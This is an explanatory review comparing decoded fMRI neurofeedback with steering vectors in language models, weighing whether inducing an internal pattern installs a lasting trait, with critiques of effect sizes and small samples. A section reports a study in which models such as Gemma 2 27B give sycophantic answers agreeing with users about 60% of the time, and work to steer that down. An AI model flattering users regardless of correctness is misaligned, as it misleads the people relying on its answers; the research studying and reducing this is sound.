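# Does inducing an internal representation reliably install the corresponding behavioural trait?

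## What it means to induce a representation and to install a trait

Inducing a representation means making a chosen pattern of internal activity occur in a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists have done this since 2011 with decoded neurofeedback, in which people earn money when a computer finds a target pattern in their brain scans, usually without knowing what the pattern stands for. Machine-learning researchers do it by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal state of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers in both fields hope the pattern will produce the corresponding behaviour. This report is about how often it does, and whether the result is a lasting trait or something smaller.

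*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* describes a typical human case. The researchers first recorded the brain activity that went with high and low confidence in a visual task. Ten people then spent four days in the scanner, where they were told to make a disc on the screen grow by changing their brain activity in any way they could. The disc was larger when their activity was closer to a target pattern, and its size determined their pay. The target was the high-confidence pattern for two days and the low-confidence pattern for the other two. The participants' confidence moved in the trained direction, but their accuracy at the task stayed the same.

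Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is correct. They took about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer, and computed the average difference between the model's internal states on the two. This difference is a direction towards sycophancy, and subtracting it from the model's internal states pushes the model away from sycophancy without rewarding it for any behaviour. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, which gave the sycophantic answer about 60% of the time, this lowered the rate by 8.9 percentage points.

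### Scans, decoders and probes

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen that usually follow it by some seconds. It measures these changes in voxels, cubes of tissue a few millimetres across. Each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*.

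The direction of the fMRI signal can also mislead researchers about neural activity. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured oxygen use alongside the fMRI signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. A decoder can still work on such voxels, because it needs only a signal that differs between two conditions, but the pattern it detects is weaker evidence that the neurons there became more active.

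A decoder is a statistical model that reads a category or a rating from a pattern of brain activity. To build one, researchers show a person two kinds of stimulus many times and treat each scan as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. They fit a boundary between the two clouds of points using part of the data, then check how well it sorts the rest. In the common version that Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *Conducting decoded neurofeedback studies*, describe, the decoder multiplies each voxel's value by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

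p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of voxel values, w the list of weights and b a constant. The participant sees the score p as the size of the disc.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (46 in Gemma 2 27B). Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. A probe is a decoder that takes activations as input instead of voxel values. Researchers can read every activation exactly, so probes avoid many of the measurement problems of fMRI, such as scanner noise and reliance on blood flow.

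A representation, in the strict sense, is internal activity that carries information about something and that the system uses in its processing. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, contrast this with looser senses. In the loosest, a person's heart rate "represents" their anxiety because the two are correlated. Decoders and probes test whether internal activity carries information, but they do not, by themselves, test whether the system uses it.

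Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that neuroscientists often conclude without warrant that the brain uses information because a decoder can extract it. Their best example is the direction of visual motion. Most cells in the brain area MT+ respond selectively to it, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, yet fMRI decoders identify it more reliably from the primary visual cortex. The decoder evidently picks up some by-product of how the signal varies across voxels, which the brain may not use at all.

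Language models allow a more direct check because researchers can delete information from them and observe the effect. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, in work that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reviews. They trained a probe to detect a property, removed the direction it relied on from the model's activations, and repeated both steps to remove the property. Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the model's task performance depended on the property. High probe accuracy is therefore a reason to intervene and test whether behaviour changes.

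### Three ways to induce a pattern

Decoded neurofeedback induces a representation through reward. The experimenter waits for activity resembling the target pattern and rewards it, without controlling how the brain produces it. Kvamme, Ros and Overgaard (2022), in *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain-behavior causality?*, point out a drawback. If activity elsewhere in the brain drives the target pattern, the reward strengthens that activity too, and it may be what changes the behaviour. They compare this to a beach where fewer parking spaces mean fewer shark attacks, but only because fewer people go swimming.

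Steering vectors induce a representation by **direct addition**. The experimenter chooses what to add, at which layer and how strongly, and so knows what started the change. The nearest equivalent for brains is magnetic stimulation through the skull, which can make a finger twitch when aimed at the right part of the motor cortex. However, it excites a patch of tissue and can't produce a chosen pattern of activity across voxels.

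**Training** changes the system itself, so that the pattern arises without intervention. For language models this usually means fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Steering, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and acts only while the model runs (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

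Reward is also a form of training, since a person who learns to produce a pattern has presumably changed in some way that outlasts the session. That change is much harder to identify than the change in a fine-tuned model, whose weights researchers can compare before and after. Adding a vector can also be close to training, because a fixed vector that the operator adds at every position amounts to one extra constant in the network, and the operator could store it there permanently.

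### From a higher score to a trait

Someone who claims to have installed a trait by inducing a representation is making five claims:

1. The decoder's or probe's score for the target pattern rises.
2. The representation itself is present, and not just some other activity that gets the same score.
3. Behaviour changes in the expected direction, because of the representation.
4. The change lasts after the reward or the addition stops.
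5. The change appears in situations unlike the original test.

Suppose researchers want to make a nervous student more self-assured. They use brain scans of the student making visual judgments to build a decoder for high confidence, then pay the student whenever the decoder's score goes up.

The student may never learn to raise the score. This happened in *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative*, where the researchers randomly assigned listeners to one of two readings of an ambiguous story, "cheating" or "paranoid", and rewarded brain activity that fitted it. The decoder's scores for the two groups did not separate, and the average feedback score fell slightly from the first run to the last. An experiment that fails in this way cannot show whether the representation would have changed behaviour. This failure is almost impossible with direct addition,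 because adding the vector itself raises the score along that direction.

The score can also rise when the representation is absent, because the formula above reduces a whole pattern to one number. With 300 voxels, the patterns that share a given score fill a space of 299 dimensions, and the student could be paid for any of them. Watanabe, Sasaki and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in fMRI Real-Time Neurofeedback*, also acknowledge that many different patterns of firing neurons can produce the same voxel pattern. They expect the brain's usual patterns of activity to narrow the possibilities considerably, but they present this as a model and call the matter an outstanding question. For language models, the equivalent worry is that a vector may include other things besides the trait it is labelled with.

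Even with the high-confidence pattern present, the student may rate every judgment as before if the brain does not use that activity to produce ratings. Partial effects are also common. In one exchange that Kelkar and colleagues print, a steered Gemma stops flattering the user and says it "must respectfully disagree", but its recorded choice between the two answer options is the same as without steering.

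Steering can also change behaviour as intended without the intended representation being the cause. Kelkar and colleagues used random vectors as a control and found that they barely affected sycophancy in Gemma. In the other model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, random vectors also lowered sycophancy on average, so part of the purpose-built vector's effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. Vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge", which point in almost unrelated directions to the sycophancy vector, achieved 68% of its effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Less sycophancy after steering is therefore weak evidence about which representation was responsible.

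Even if the student reports more confidence, the ratings may drift back within a week. A steered model reverts as soon as the operator stops adding the vector, because steering leaves its weights unchanged. The student may also rate visual judgments more confidently for months but still say nothing in seminars. Braun notes the same weakness in steering vectors, which often lose their effect when prompts differ from those used to build them.

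The list sets out what a claim needs, but events do not always follow its order. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues warn that participants may need at least four sessions before their scores rise, and that behaviour can change sooner. They explain that if a pattern occasionally occurs by chance and is followed by money each time, it may gain a pleasant association without becoming more frequent. That may be a good treatment for a fear, but it would be a mistake to attribute the improvement to a stronger representation.

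These distinctions separate three outcomes that all tend to be called "effects". A momentary change in output lasts only as long as the intervention, as when a model disagrees more under a steering vector. A learned change in one response persists but stays close to what the researchers trained. For example, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues recount that in the first decoded neurofeedback experiment, people became better at seeing lines at the one angle whose brain pattern had earned them money. A trait is a disposition that shows across varied situations and lasts without continued intervention.

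A change in behaviour can be broad without being lasting, and vice versa. A steering vector might make a model blunter in every conversation, but only while it is switched on. The improvement at a single angle might last for months without extending to other angles. Retesting the same task right after training measures neither breadth nor duration, and evidence for a trait has to cover both.

### Effect sizes and small samples

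Studies of people usually report the size of a change in one of three ways. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are, so d = 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation. Hedges' g is Cohen's d reduced slightly, because d tends to be a little too high in small samples. Partial eta-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that one factor explains, after excluding the variation due to the other factors studied.

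When the same people take a test before and after training, the same result can yield two very different values of d or g. Some researchers divide the average change by the spread of the scores, and others divide it by the spread of the individual changes, which is often much smaller.

Sample size matters more. Scanner time is expensive, and the decoded neurofeedback experiments that Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues cite had between 10 and 24 participants. If a study compares two groups of ten people and observes a d of 0.8, which is conventionally considered large, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.7, which includes both no effect and a very large one. With a hundred people in each group, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.1.

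Small samples also bias which results get published. With ten people per group, a difference reaches statistical significance only if d is above about 0.94. If the true effect were 0.4, every significant result would overstate it by a factor of more than two, and studies with more accurate estimates would be treated as having failed to find an effect. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues write that experiments of this size can uncover only relatively large effects. They recommend comparing each person's results across conditions, which removes much of the variation between people and lets a small sample detect smaller effects.

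## How decoded neurofeedback works, and whether it produces the intended brain activity

*Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) describes the first decoded neurofeedback experiment, in which ten people trained and became better at seeing lines at one angle. The experiment is still a good guide to the method, because later ones changed little except the target. Critics and defenders have since argued over whether the participants produced the brain pattern for that angle.

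### From brain scan to payment

The experiment began with a vision test, in which participants saw a striped patch partly hidden by visual noise and said which of three angles (10°, 70° or 130°) the stripes had. On another day they looked at such patches in the scanner, 80 times for each angle. The researchers used these scans to build a decoder for V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process visual input. Their fitting method dropped voxels that did not help tell the angles apart and kept an average of 239 per person. Four participants then trained for five days and six for ten. Afterwards, everyone repeated the vision test.

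The researchers picked one angle at random as each person's target and told nobody which it was. No stripes appeared during training. The researchers told participants only to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" so that a green disc, shown six seconds later, would be as large as possible. The disc's size represented the decoder's estimate of how likely their brain activity was to belong to the target angle, and their bonus was proportional to the disc's average size.

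*The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* (Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021) describes five later experiments that share this design. Each trial starts with six seconds of "induction", when the participant tries to change their brain activity. A computer then corrects the scans for head movement, shifts them by six seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow, removes slow drift, rescales each voxel and averages the three scans that cover the induction period. The decoder turns the result into a disc worth up to 300 yen. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 3,000 yen on top of a fixed 8,000 yen.

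Head movement is a particular hazard because a shift of less than one voxel can send signals from the wrong tissue to the decoder. To catch this, the researchers correlated every incoming pattern with the average pattern from the decoder-building session. The correlation fell below their threshold of about 0.85 in 0.1% to 3.7% of trials, depending on the experiment.

The disc appears only once per trial because, according to Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, a clearly bounded induction period lets people connect the reward to their brain activity in those few seconds. They add that, in simulations, this arrangement works better than continuous feedback when participants have no strategy to follow. A typical session has about ten runs of 16 trials.

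### One score, many patterns

The decoder formula given earlier turns a weighted sum of voxel signals, r = w·x + b, into a probability. *Toward a comprehensive understanding of the neural mechanisms of decoded neurofeedback* (Shibata, Lisi and colleagues, 2019) describes two variants. A decoder for a continuous rating, such as liking for a face, uses r itself as the score. A decoder for three angles computes a sum for each angle and converts the three sums into probabilities.

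Take a two-category decoder with only three voxels, weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, and b = 0. Suppose that real stripes evoke the pattern in the first row:

| Pattern | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Score r | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evoked by real stripes | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Only voxel 1 changes | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Voxel 1 does not change | 0 | −2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

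If a full-sized disc pays 300 yen, a participant would earn about 257 yen for each pattern. A participant who raised voxel 1 to a value of 3 and left the others at zero would get a probability of 0.95 and earn more than one who reproduced the real pattern exactly.

In the 2011 experiment, the score was around chance for the first 30 trials, rose during the first day and was above chance on average over the whole of training. Shibata and colleagues also ruled out the simplest explanation, that participants had made V1 and V2 more active overall. The decoder's positive and negative weights were almost balanced, so a uniform increase would largely have cancelled out, and the scans showed activity rising in some voxels and falling in others. The participants had therefore learned to produce some kind of pattern, but these results do not establish that it was the pattern that real stripes evoke.

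### Huang's objections and the reply

Tsung-Ren Huang, a psychologist at National Taiwan University, doubted both the learning and its explanation in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions* (2016). Huang pointed out that participants cannot observe their own voxels. They can only try different things and watch the disc, and there is no limit to what they might try. Huang found it unclear how anyone could succeed within 180 attempts, the most a participant made in a day.

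Huang also argued that different mental strategies, and different neurons inside the voxels, could produce the same voxel pattern. This would explain why the participants never experienced seeing stripes while supposedly producing the brain activity for them.

Huang also questioned where the learning took place. The researchers had recorded the target pattern before training and then paid people to keep reproducing it. Huang reasoned that an unchanged pattern in V1 and V2 cannot explain improved vision, so the change probably happened in later areas such as V3 and V4, which became better at decoding the signal. Huang proposed that this happened through Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. A small simulated network that learned this way improved only on the pattern it had received repeatedly, much like the human participants.

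Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation"*, agreed that a blind search would be hopeless. If each of 239 voxels could only go up or down, there would be 2²³⁹ (about 9 × 10⁷¹) combinations, and they said as few as 100 trials were available. But they argued that the search is not blind, because existing connections between neurons restrict the brain to a much smaller set of patterns. They also argued that patterns like the target already occur by chance, so reward only has to make them more frequent.

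Their best evidence came from principal component analysis, which finds groups of voxels that rise and fall together and ranks these "components" by their share of the total variation. Ten components accounted for about 60% of the variation, both when people looked at stripes and during training. The ten components from the stripe-viewing session also accounted for more than 40% of the variation during training. The researchers calculated that ten components would account for about 4% if the voxels varied independently. That benchmark is too low, because the components are chosen to capture the most variation in the sample, including chance variation. With 240 trials and 239 voxels, pure noise would give closer to 15%. But 60% is still far above 15%, and Huang's picture of an unrestricted search does not fit these data.

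The finding is weaker evidence about neurons, because breathing, shared blood supply and small head movements can also make voxels rise and fall together. In their 2019 review, Shibata and colleagues concede that the measurement might produce the low number of components, and that they "only presume" that activity in the underlying neurons also has few components. The review also includes a much weaker test of whether fewer than 80% of the components account for 80% of the variation. This is true of virtually any dataset, because the analysis ranks components from largest to smallest.

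Several of the other replies assume what they set out to prove:

- Shibata and colleagues write that the participants learned to induce the target pattern, and that this "proves" the search space is small. What they observed was a rising score. Whether the target pattern was behind it is the point in dispute.
- They argue that the method must control activity at the level of neurons, since improved vision is a sign of change in neurons. Any lasting improvement involves some change in neurons, and Huang's explanation includes one too, in different areas.
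- They cite the strong correlation between people's total scores and their gains in vision (r = 0.87) as evidence of change within V1 and V2. Huang's model predicts the same correlation, because later areas would learn more from a pattern that occurred more often.

The researchers had better evidence that brain activity during training came to resemble activity during real viewing, which they could compare without relying on the decoder's score. However, the effect is small. In the 2019 reanalysis of only six people who trained for ten days, the overall increase in resemblance narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), while the increase in the components most relevant to angle reached it (p = 0.037). Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only changes in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach. The researchers also plotted one participant's activity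 on the fifth day and found it close to the activity for real stripes. But they had chosen the plot's three axes because these best separated the angles, so closeness on the plot is similar to a high decoder score.

The 2019 review adds another answer to the search problem. With a linear decoder, raising one voxel's activity by one unit always changes r by that voxel's weight, regardless of the other voxels. Each voxel can therefore improve the score separately, and the brain does not need to find one particular combination. It still has to work out which changes raise the score when it gets only one number per trial, but this is much easier than testing 2²³⁹ combinations. This also strengthens Huang's objection about multiple causes, because if people can raise the score without finding a particular combination, a high score is weaker evidence that they have found the intended one.

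Shibata and colleagues, who disclose that they are inventors of patents related to the method, also simulated the experiment with a network of 714 artificial neurons feeding into 50 voxels. After 1,800 trials of reward based only on the voxels, the neurons settled into the target angle's pattern more often. The researchers had wired the network so that its activity always settled into the pattern for some angle, so the simulation shows that their explanation could work if real neurons are similarly restricted. The simulation also predicted that participants' activity while they just looked at the centre of the screen would move towards the target by the tenth day, but the researchers detected no such change.

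The reply is a fairly good answer to the claim that people could not learn the task in the time available, but it does not show that they learned it by producing the neural activity that real stripes evoke.

### Testing whether the information leaks

Even if the right pattern appears in V1 and V2, it may also appear in other regions, and activity there could be what improves vision. To check, researchers run a "leak" analysis. For each training trial, they try to use activity in another region to predict the score the decoder gave the target region. If the prediction works, both regions contain information about the target pattern.

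In the 2011 experiment, Shibata and colleagues tried this with V3, V4 and regions in the parietal and frontal lobes. Each accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the score. The researchers then checked whether their scans of these regions were too poor to reveal anything. Decoders built for the same regions could identify the angle of real stripes better than chance, so the information was detectable there when people were looking at the stripes. Two later experiments, on colour and on liking for faces, similarly found significant leakage while people saw colours or rated faces, but not during neurofeedback.

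A leak may still have gone undetected, as the method's inventors acknowledge. A leak that is significant in one condition and not in the other may be about the same size in both, and Shibata and colleagues write that future work should compare the two statistically. Signals during training are also probably weaker than signals from real images, which would make a leak harder to find. In addition, the analysis looks only for information about the target. When the reviewers pooled data from 73 participants in five experiments, they found that the insula, the cerebellum and several movement-related and parietal areas became more active during induction, whichever region was the target. The analysis cannot rule out that this wider activity affects behaviour.

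If the leak analysis is right, the induced activity also differs in an important respect from the activity of seeing. When a person sees stripes, information about the angle of the stripes reaches V3 and V4, as the researchers confirmed with their own decoders. During neurofeedback, that information would stay in V1 and V2. This fits Huang's suggestion that different neurons produce the same voxel pattern.

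### What participants know about the target

If participants worked out the target, they could raise their scores by imagining tilted lines, and that alone might improve their vision. The researchers therefore asked them, after the final test, what they thought the disc represented. Nobody in the 2011 experiment gave an answer close to the truth. The researchers then told them that the disc had tracked one of the three angles and asked them to pick which one, and they did no better than chance. According to Shibata and colleagues, only two of the 90 participants in decoded neurofeedback experiments up to 2018 said they had occasionally used a strategy related to the target.

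Participants' reports of their strategies are stronger evidence than their answers to the angle question. With ten people and three options, at least seven would have to pick correctly for the result to differ significantly from chance, so the angle question could miss partial awareness. The strategy reports may be incomplete, because people may forget a strategy or never notice that they had one. The reviewers reply that anyone who found a strategy that worked would remember it, which is plausible but also an assumption. Still, it is hard to believe that most participants deliberately pictured the target and almost none mentioned it. Whether expectation could influence the results in other ways is part of the wider dispute about placebo effects.

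### Learning by removing noise

How people raise a score without knowing what it measures remains unclear. The 2019 review attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which activity that happens to earn money becomes more likely to recur. *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance* (Azimi Asrari and Peters, 2025) proposes that people also learn how noisy their own representations are, and then reduce the noise. The idea comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. A brain could do something similar without knowing which pattern of activity it is meant to reach.

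The researchers used scans of 45 people from three earlier experiments and trained a separate small network to imitate each person. The network took in one of the person's voxel patterns, removed estimated noise over 40 steps and received the decoder's score for the result as its reward. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design to maximise the score directly by calculating exactly how each change would affect it, which no human participant can do. Both kinds of network eventually became much better at the task than the people, so the researchers stopped training each one when its patterns best matched the person's.

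At that point the two kinds of network matched people's voxel patterns about equally well. But the noise-removing networks accounted for 73% to 78% of the differences between people in average reward, compared with 8% to 32% for the other kind. Also grouping people by how their networks removed noise raised the figures to 86% to 92%, although some groups had only four or five members.

These percentages are weaker evidence about the brain than they appear. The researchers chose each stopping point using the same person's brain patterns, and the reward is calculated directly from those patterns, so the percentages don't show how well the networks would predict success in new people. The second network also lacked both the noise-estimation goal and trial-and-error learning, and trial-and-error learning alone might explain the first network's advantage. If so, the results would support the 2019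 account equally well. Testing the noise-removal hypothesis would require a rival network that learns by trial and error without estimating noise.

### When induction fails

Many people never learn to control the feedback. *Can we predict real‐time fMRI neurofeedback learning success from pretraining brain activity?* gives an average failure rate of about 38% in fMRI neurofeedback studies that reported such participants. The average leaves out studies that reported no failures, so the rate across all studies could be lower. *Aesthetics, illusion of success and age interactions* cites an estimate of up to 50% for neurofeedback in general. Neither figure is specific to decoded neurofeedback, and both depend on how researchers defined success. The main result of the 2011 experiment was an average over ten people, which could be above chance even if two or three of them learned nothing. *DecNefLab*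 (Olza, Santana and Soto, 2025) lists individual differences in learning among the main obstacles to progress in decoded neurofeedback.

Oblak, Lewis-Peacock and Sulzer (2017), in *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning*, describe the causes of such failures as poorly understood. In a later experiment, reported in *A simulation-based approach to improve decoded neurofeedback performance* (Oblak, Sulzer and Lewis-Peacock, 2019), the same researchers identified bad feedback as one possible cause. They built decoders for the brain patterns of four fingers of the right hand and found that poor timing or a poor choice of brain region made the decoders less accurate. Simulations based on pre-training scans helped predict which participants would do well. Some people who seem unable to learn may therefore be seeing a feedback disc that has little to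 do with their brain activity.

Researchers can check for this problem in advance, because they can measure each person's decoder accuracy in the session used to build the decoder. Excluding people with weak decoders is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether a pattern changes behaviour, since those people would never receive useful feedback. But the success rate among the rest will then overstate how often the method works in the population, unless the researchers also count the people they excluded.

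Weak decoding may explain why the neurofeedback in *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative* failed, as described earlier. The 20 participants listened four times to a 12-minute story by J. D. Salinger, in which a man telephones a friend to ask where his wife is while an unnamed woman lies in the friend's bed. The researchers told them that the woman could be the wife or the friend's girlfriend, and that the feedback would show which reading to adopt. Participants therefore knew far more about the task than people in most decoded neurofeedback experiments, yet the two groups later answered questions about the story almost identically. Their sympathy for the two men differed slightly in the expected direction (p = 0.041, one-tailed).

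The researchers had trained the decoder on other people's brain activity. Before each of the seven scored passages, participants said which reading they were about to adopt, and on average the decoder could not reliably tell the two readings apart. The better it worked for a participant, the more likely that participant was to end up with the assigned reading (r = 0.56, 95% confidence interval about 0.16 to 0.80, 20 participants). The researchers could not tell whether the decoder's poor performance was due to the decoder itself or to some people having trouble switching between readings when they tried.

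The story listeners also had much less practice. They received at most 28 scores, one for each of seven passages in four runs, all in one visit, while participants in the 2011 experiment averaged 788 trials over five days or 1,638 over ten. The story experiment is therefore weak evidence that people cannot learn to induce an interpretation, but it does show that knowing both possible targets and having money at stake is not enough to induce one when the feedback is inaccurate and scarce. Even among the ten people whose readings the decoder distinguished best, the average shift towards the assigned reading was not statistically significant.

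## Experiments on perception, confidence and preference

Researchers cannot tell from a rising decoder score exactly which neural activity produced it, but they can test whether behaviour changes as the target pattern predicts and whether other behaviour stays the same. They have done this for tilted lines, colours, moving dots, liking for faces and confidence. Behaviour usually changed in the predicted direction, but the changes did not extend far beyond what people had trained on, and most of the evidence comes from one network of laboratories.

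### Seeing lines, colours and motion

In the 2011 experiment, Shibata and colleagues trained people to produce V1 and V2 activity for one of three angles, so people should have become better at recognising that angle but not the other two. They tested each angle at four levels of visual noise, before and after training. Accuracy for the target angle rose significantly at one level, where the signal-to-noise ratio was 6%, and there was no such gain for the other two angles. The result therefore rests on a single noise level, although the others may have been too easy or too hard for a gain to appear.

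Cohen's d for this gain is about 1.8, which is the t statistic (the average change divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the number of people, or 5.60/√10. The same calculation, which uses the spread of individual changes, works for the other experiments. With only ten people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.8. The gain was also measured at the best of four noise levels, so it probably overstates the true effect.

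Six other people took both tests without training and did not improve, so practice at the test does not explain the gain. But these controls never earned money for enlarging a disc, so comparing them with the trained group cannot rule out a general boost in motivation. The untrained angles are a better comparison, because a more motivated person would have tried harder at all three angles. The final test took place on a separate day after training, and the researchers describe no later test.

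Amano, Shibata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas*, tried to create a new association between orientation and colour. Twelve people looked at grey vertical stripes for six seconds at a time while trying to enlarge a disc. They did not know that the disc's size depended on how closely activity in V1 and V2 resembled the response to red stripes rather than green ones. After three days, the researchers showed them stripes in eight tints from green to red and asked whether they looked red or green.

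People called neutral grey vertical stripes "red" more than half the time (d ≈ 1.1), as expected if vertical stripes now evoked the pattern for red. Vertical stripes also had to be greener than oblique ones before people called them red and green equally often (p = 0.018).

Horizontal stripes never appeared during training but looked slightly green afterwards, an effect the researchers had not planned. The shift was barely significant at first (p = 0.046) and clearer months later. Amano and colleagues acknowledge that pairing red with vertical lines would not by itself produce it. They suggest that because the decoder only distinguished red from green, people learned a state of "red, not green", which changed how the neurons for the two colours inhibit each other. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs its own test. A simpler possibility is that people who see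 many vertical stripes as red start to judge the other stripes by comparison. In either case, the target pattern predicted only part of the change in behaviour.

The experiment also lacked a test of colour perception before training. The conclusion that perception changed depends on comparing vertical with oblique stripes, and the trained group with six untrained people. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.040).

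Its great strength is the follow-up, in which vertical stripes still looked reddish to the trained group three to five months later. The statistics for this retest imply that nine of the twelve people took part. Two related illusions do not explain the result. In one, people who have looked at coloured stripes later see the same colour in grey ones, but the illusion lasts less than a day. In the other, the better-known McCollough effect, they see the opposite colour.

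Where the association formed is less certain. In a commentary on the experiment, *Neuroscience: Incepting Associations*, deBettencourt and Norman (2016) note that dense connections between brain regions make it hard to isolate the role of any one of them. Amano and colleagues concede that areas beyond V1 and V2 may have contributed. They propose testing whether the effect transfers from one eye to the other, or from one part of the visual field to another.

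Wang, Tamaki and colleagues (2021), in *Visual perceptual learning of a primitive feature in human V1/V2*, extended the 2011 design to motion. They aimed to induce the V1 and V2 response to a cloud of dots drifting in a 60° range of directions. The decoder distinguished two such clouds only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average feedback score of the eight trained people still rose by 5.4 percentage points between the first and last of three sessions.

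Afterwards they were better at recognising directions within the trained range (d = 0.91, p = 0.037) and no better within an untrained range. The researchers tested them with dots that moved differently from those used to build the decoder, so the gain carried over to a somewhat new stimulus. But the improvement in the trained range was not significantly larger than the change in the untrained one (d = 0.61, p = 0.129), so the result is compatible with learning specific to the trained range but does not establish it. An experiment with eight people would detect a true difference of that size only about a third of the time.

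### Liking for faces, pushed up or down

In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues targeted the cingulate cortex, a strip of tissue on the inner side of each half of the brain. They chose it after a pilot with three people, in which its activity reflected ratings of faces more accurately than that of six other regions.

In the main experiment, 24 people rated 400 photographs of faces from 1 to 10. For each person, the researchers picked 15 faces with neutral ratings for training and set aside another 15 for comparison. On each trial, the person saw a training face for half a second and then had six seconds to enlarge the disc. For 12 people the disc grew when the decoder estimated that they liked the face more, and for the other 12 it grew when the decoder estimated that they liked it less. Everyone received the same instructions,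 and at the end nobody could tell which group they had been in.

After three days, liking for the training faces had risen in one group (d ≈ 1.4) and fallen in the other (d ≈ 1.0). Neither group changed its ratings of the 15 faces left out of training. Six more people who saw the same faces without neurofeedback did not change their ratings either. The change in ratings depended on both the group and the type of face (p = 0.0001, partial eta-squared ≈ 0.49).

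Training two groups in opposite directions makes this much stronger evidence than training one group would. Both groups spent the same time in the scanner, saw their faces equally often and tried to earn the same bonus, so if familiarity, money or eagerness to please had raised the ratings, it should have raised them in both. The two groups earned about the same, yet one came to like its faces less. Average activity in the cingulate cortex did not differ between the groups, so the direction of the effect followed the pattern of activity and not its overall strength.

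People whose decoder scores moved further also changed their ratings more. The correlation was 0.78 across both groups, but this figure is inflated because the researchers pushed the groups in opposite directions on both measures. When they reversed the signs for the lower-liking group, the correlation fell to 0.57, which is still fairly strong. For each one-point shift in the decoder's estimated rating, the rating people gave changed by roughly one point.

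People may still have learned to induce something other than liking for a face. If some of them happened to think of something pleasant while trying to enlarge the disc, and the disc grew, they could have learned to have pleasant thoughts after seeing those faces, and those thoughts could have made them like the faces more. Shibata and colleagues argue against a role for general emotion because the decoder's estimates shifted only during the six-second induction period of each trial. But people would have had such thoughts mainly in that period, while they were trying to enlarge the disc, so the timing does not rule this explanation out.

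The final ratings took place 20 minutes after the last training trial, so the experiment cannot show whether the new preferences lasted until the next day. The participants changed their opinion of 15 photographs, but their ratings of the other faces stayed the same. This also counts against describing the result as a trait, such as a general tendency to like faces more or less.

### Confidence without a change in accuracy

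The confidence experiment described at the start also trained people in both directions, but the same ten people did both trainings. They watched dots drifting left or right, said which way the dots were moving and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The target pattern covered a region of the parietal lobe and three regions of the prefrontal cortex. The two trainings were a week apart, and five people did the high-confidence training first while the other five did the low-confidence training first.

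Two papers report this experiment, and they should count as one piece of evidence because they use the same data. *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* focuses on what confidence is. *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional confidence changes within single participants* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2017) examines the order of training.

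Confidence moved in the intended direction after 16 of the 20 training periods, nine upward and seven downward. In the first week, upward training raised the average rating by an estimated 0.37 points, which Cortese and colleagues describe as about 20% of the starting level, or 40% of the standard deviation of the ratings. The researchers' adjusted figures for both weeks show much the same change, but dividing it by the spread of people's individual changes gives a d of about 1.4.

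The evidence for downward training is much weaker. Confidence did not fall significantly in either group of five. Pooling all ten people gave p = 0.087 on a one-tailed test. The researchers reached significance (p = 0.047, also one-tailed) after scaling up the second week's changes to compensate for a weaker effect that week. This adjustment assumes that the second week's effect was the same but weaker, and it also enlarges chance variation. The fairest comparison is between the two groups in the first week, when no earlier training could interfere. They differed significantly (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests), but the published statistics imply that the researchers compared the groups as matched pairs, although they contained different people.

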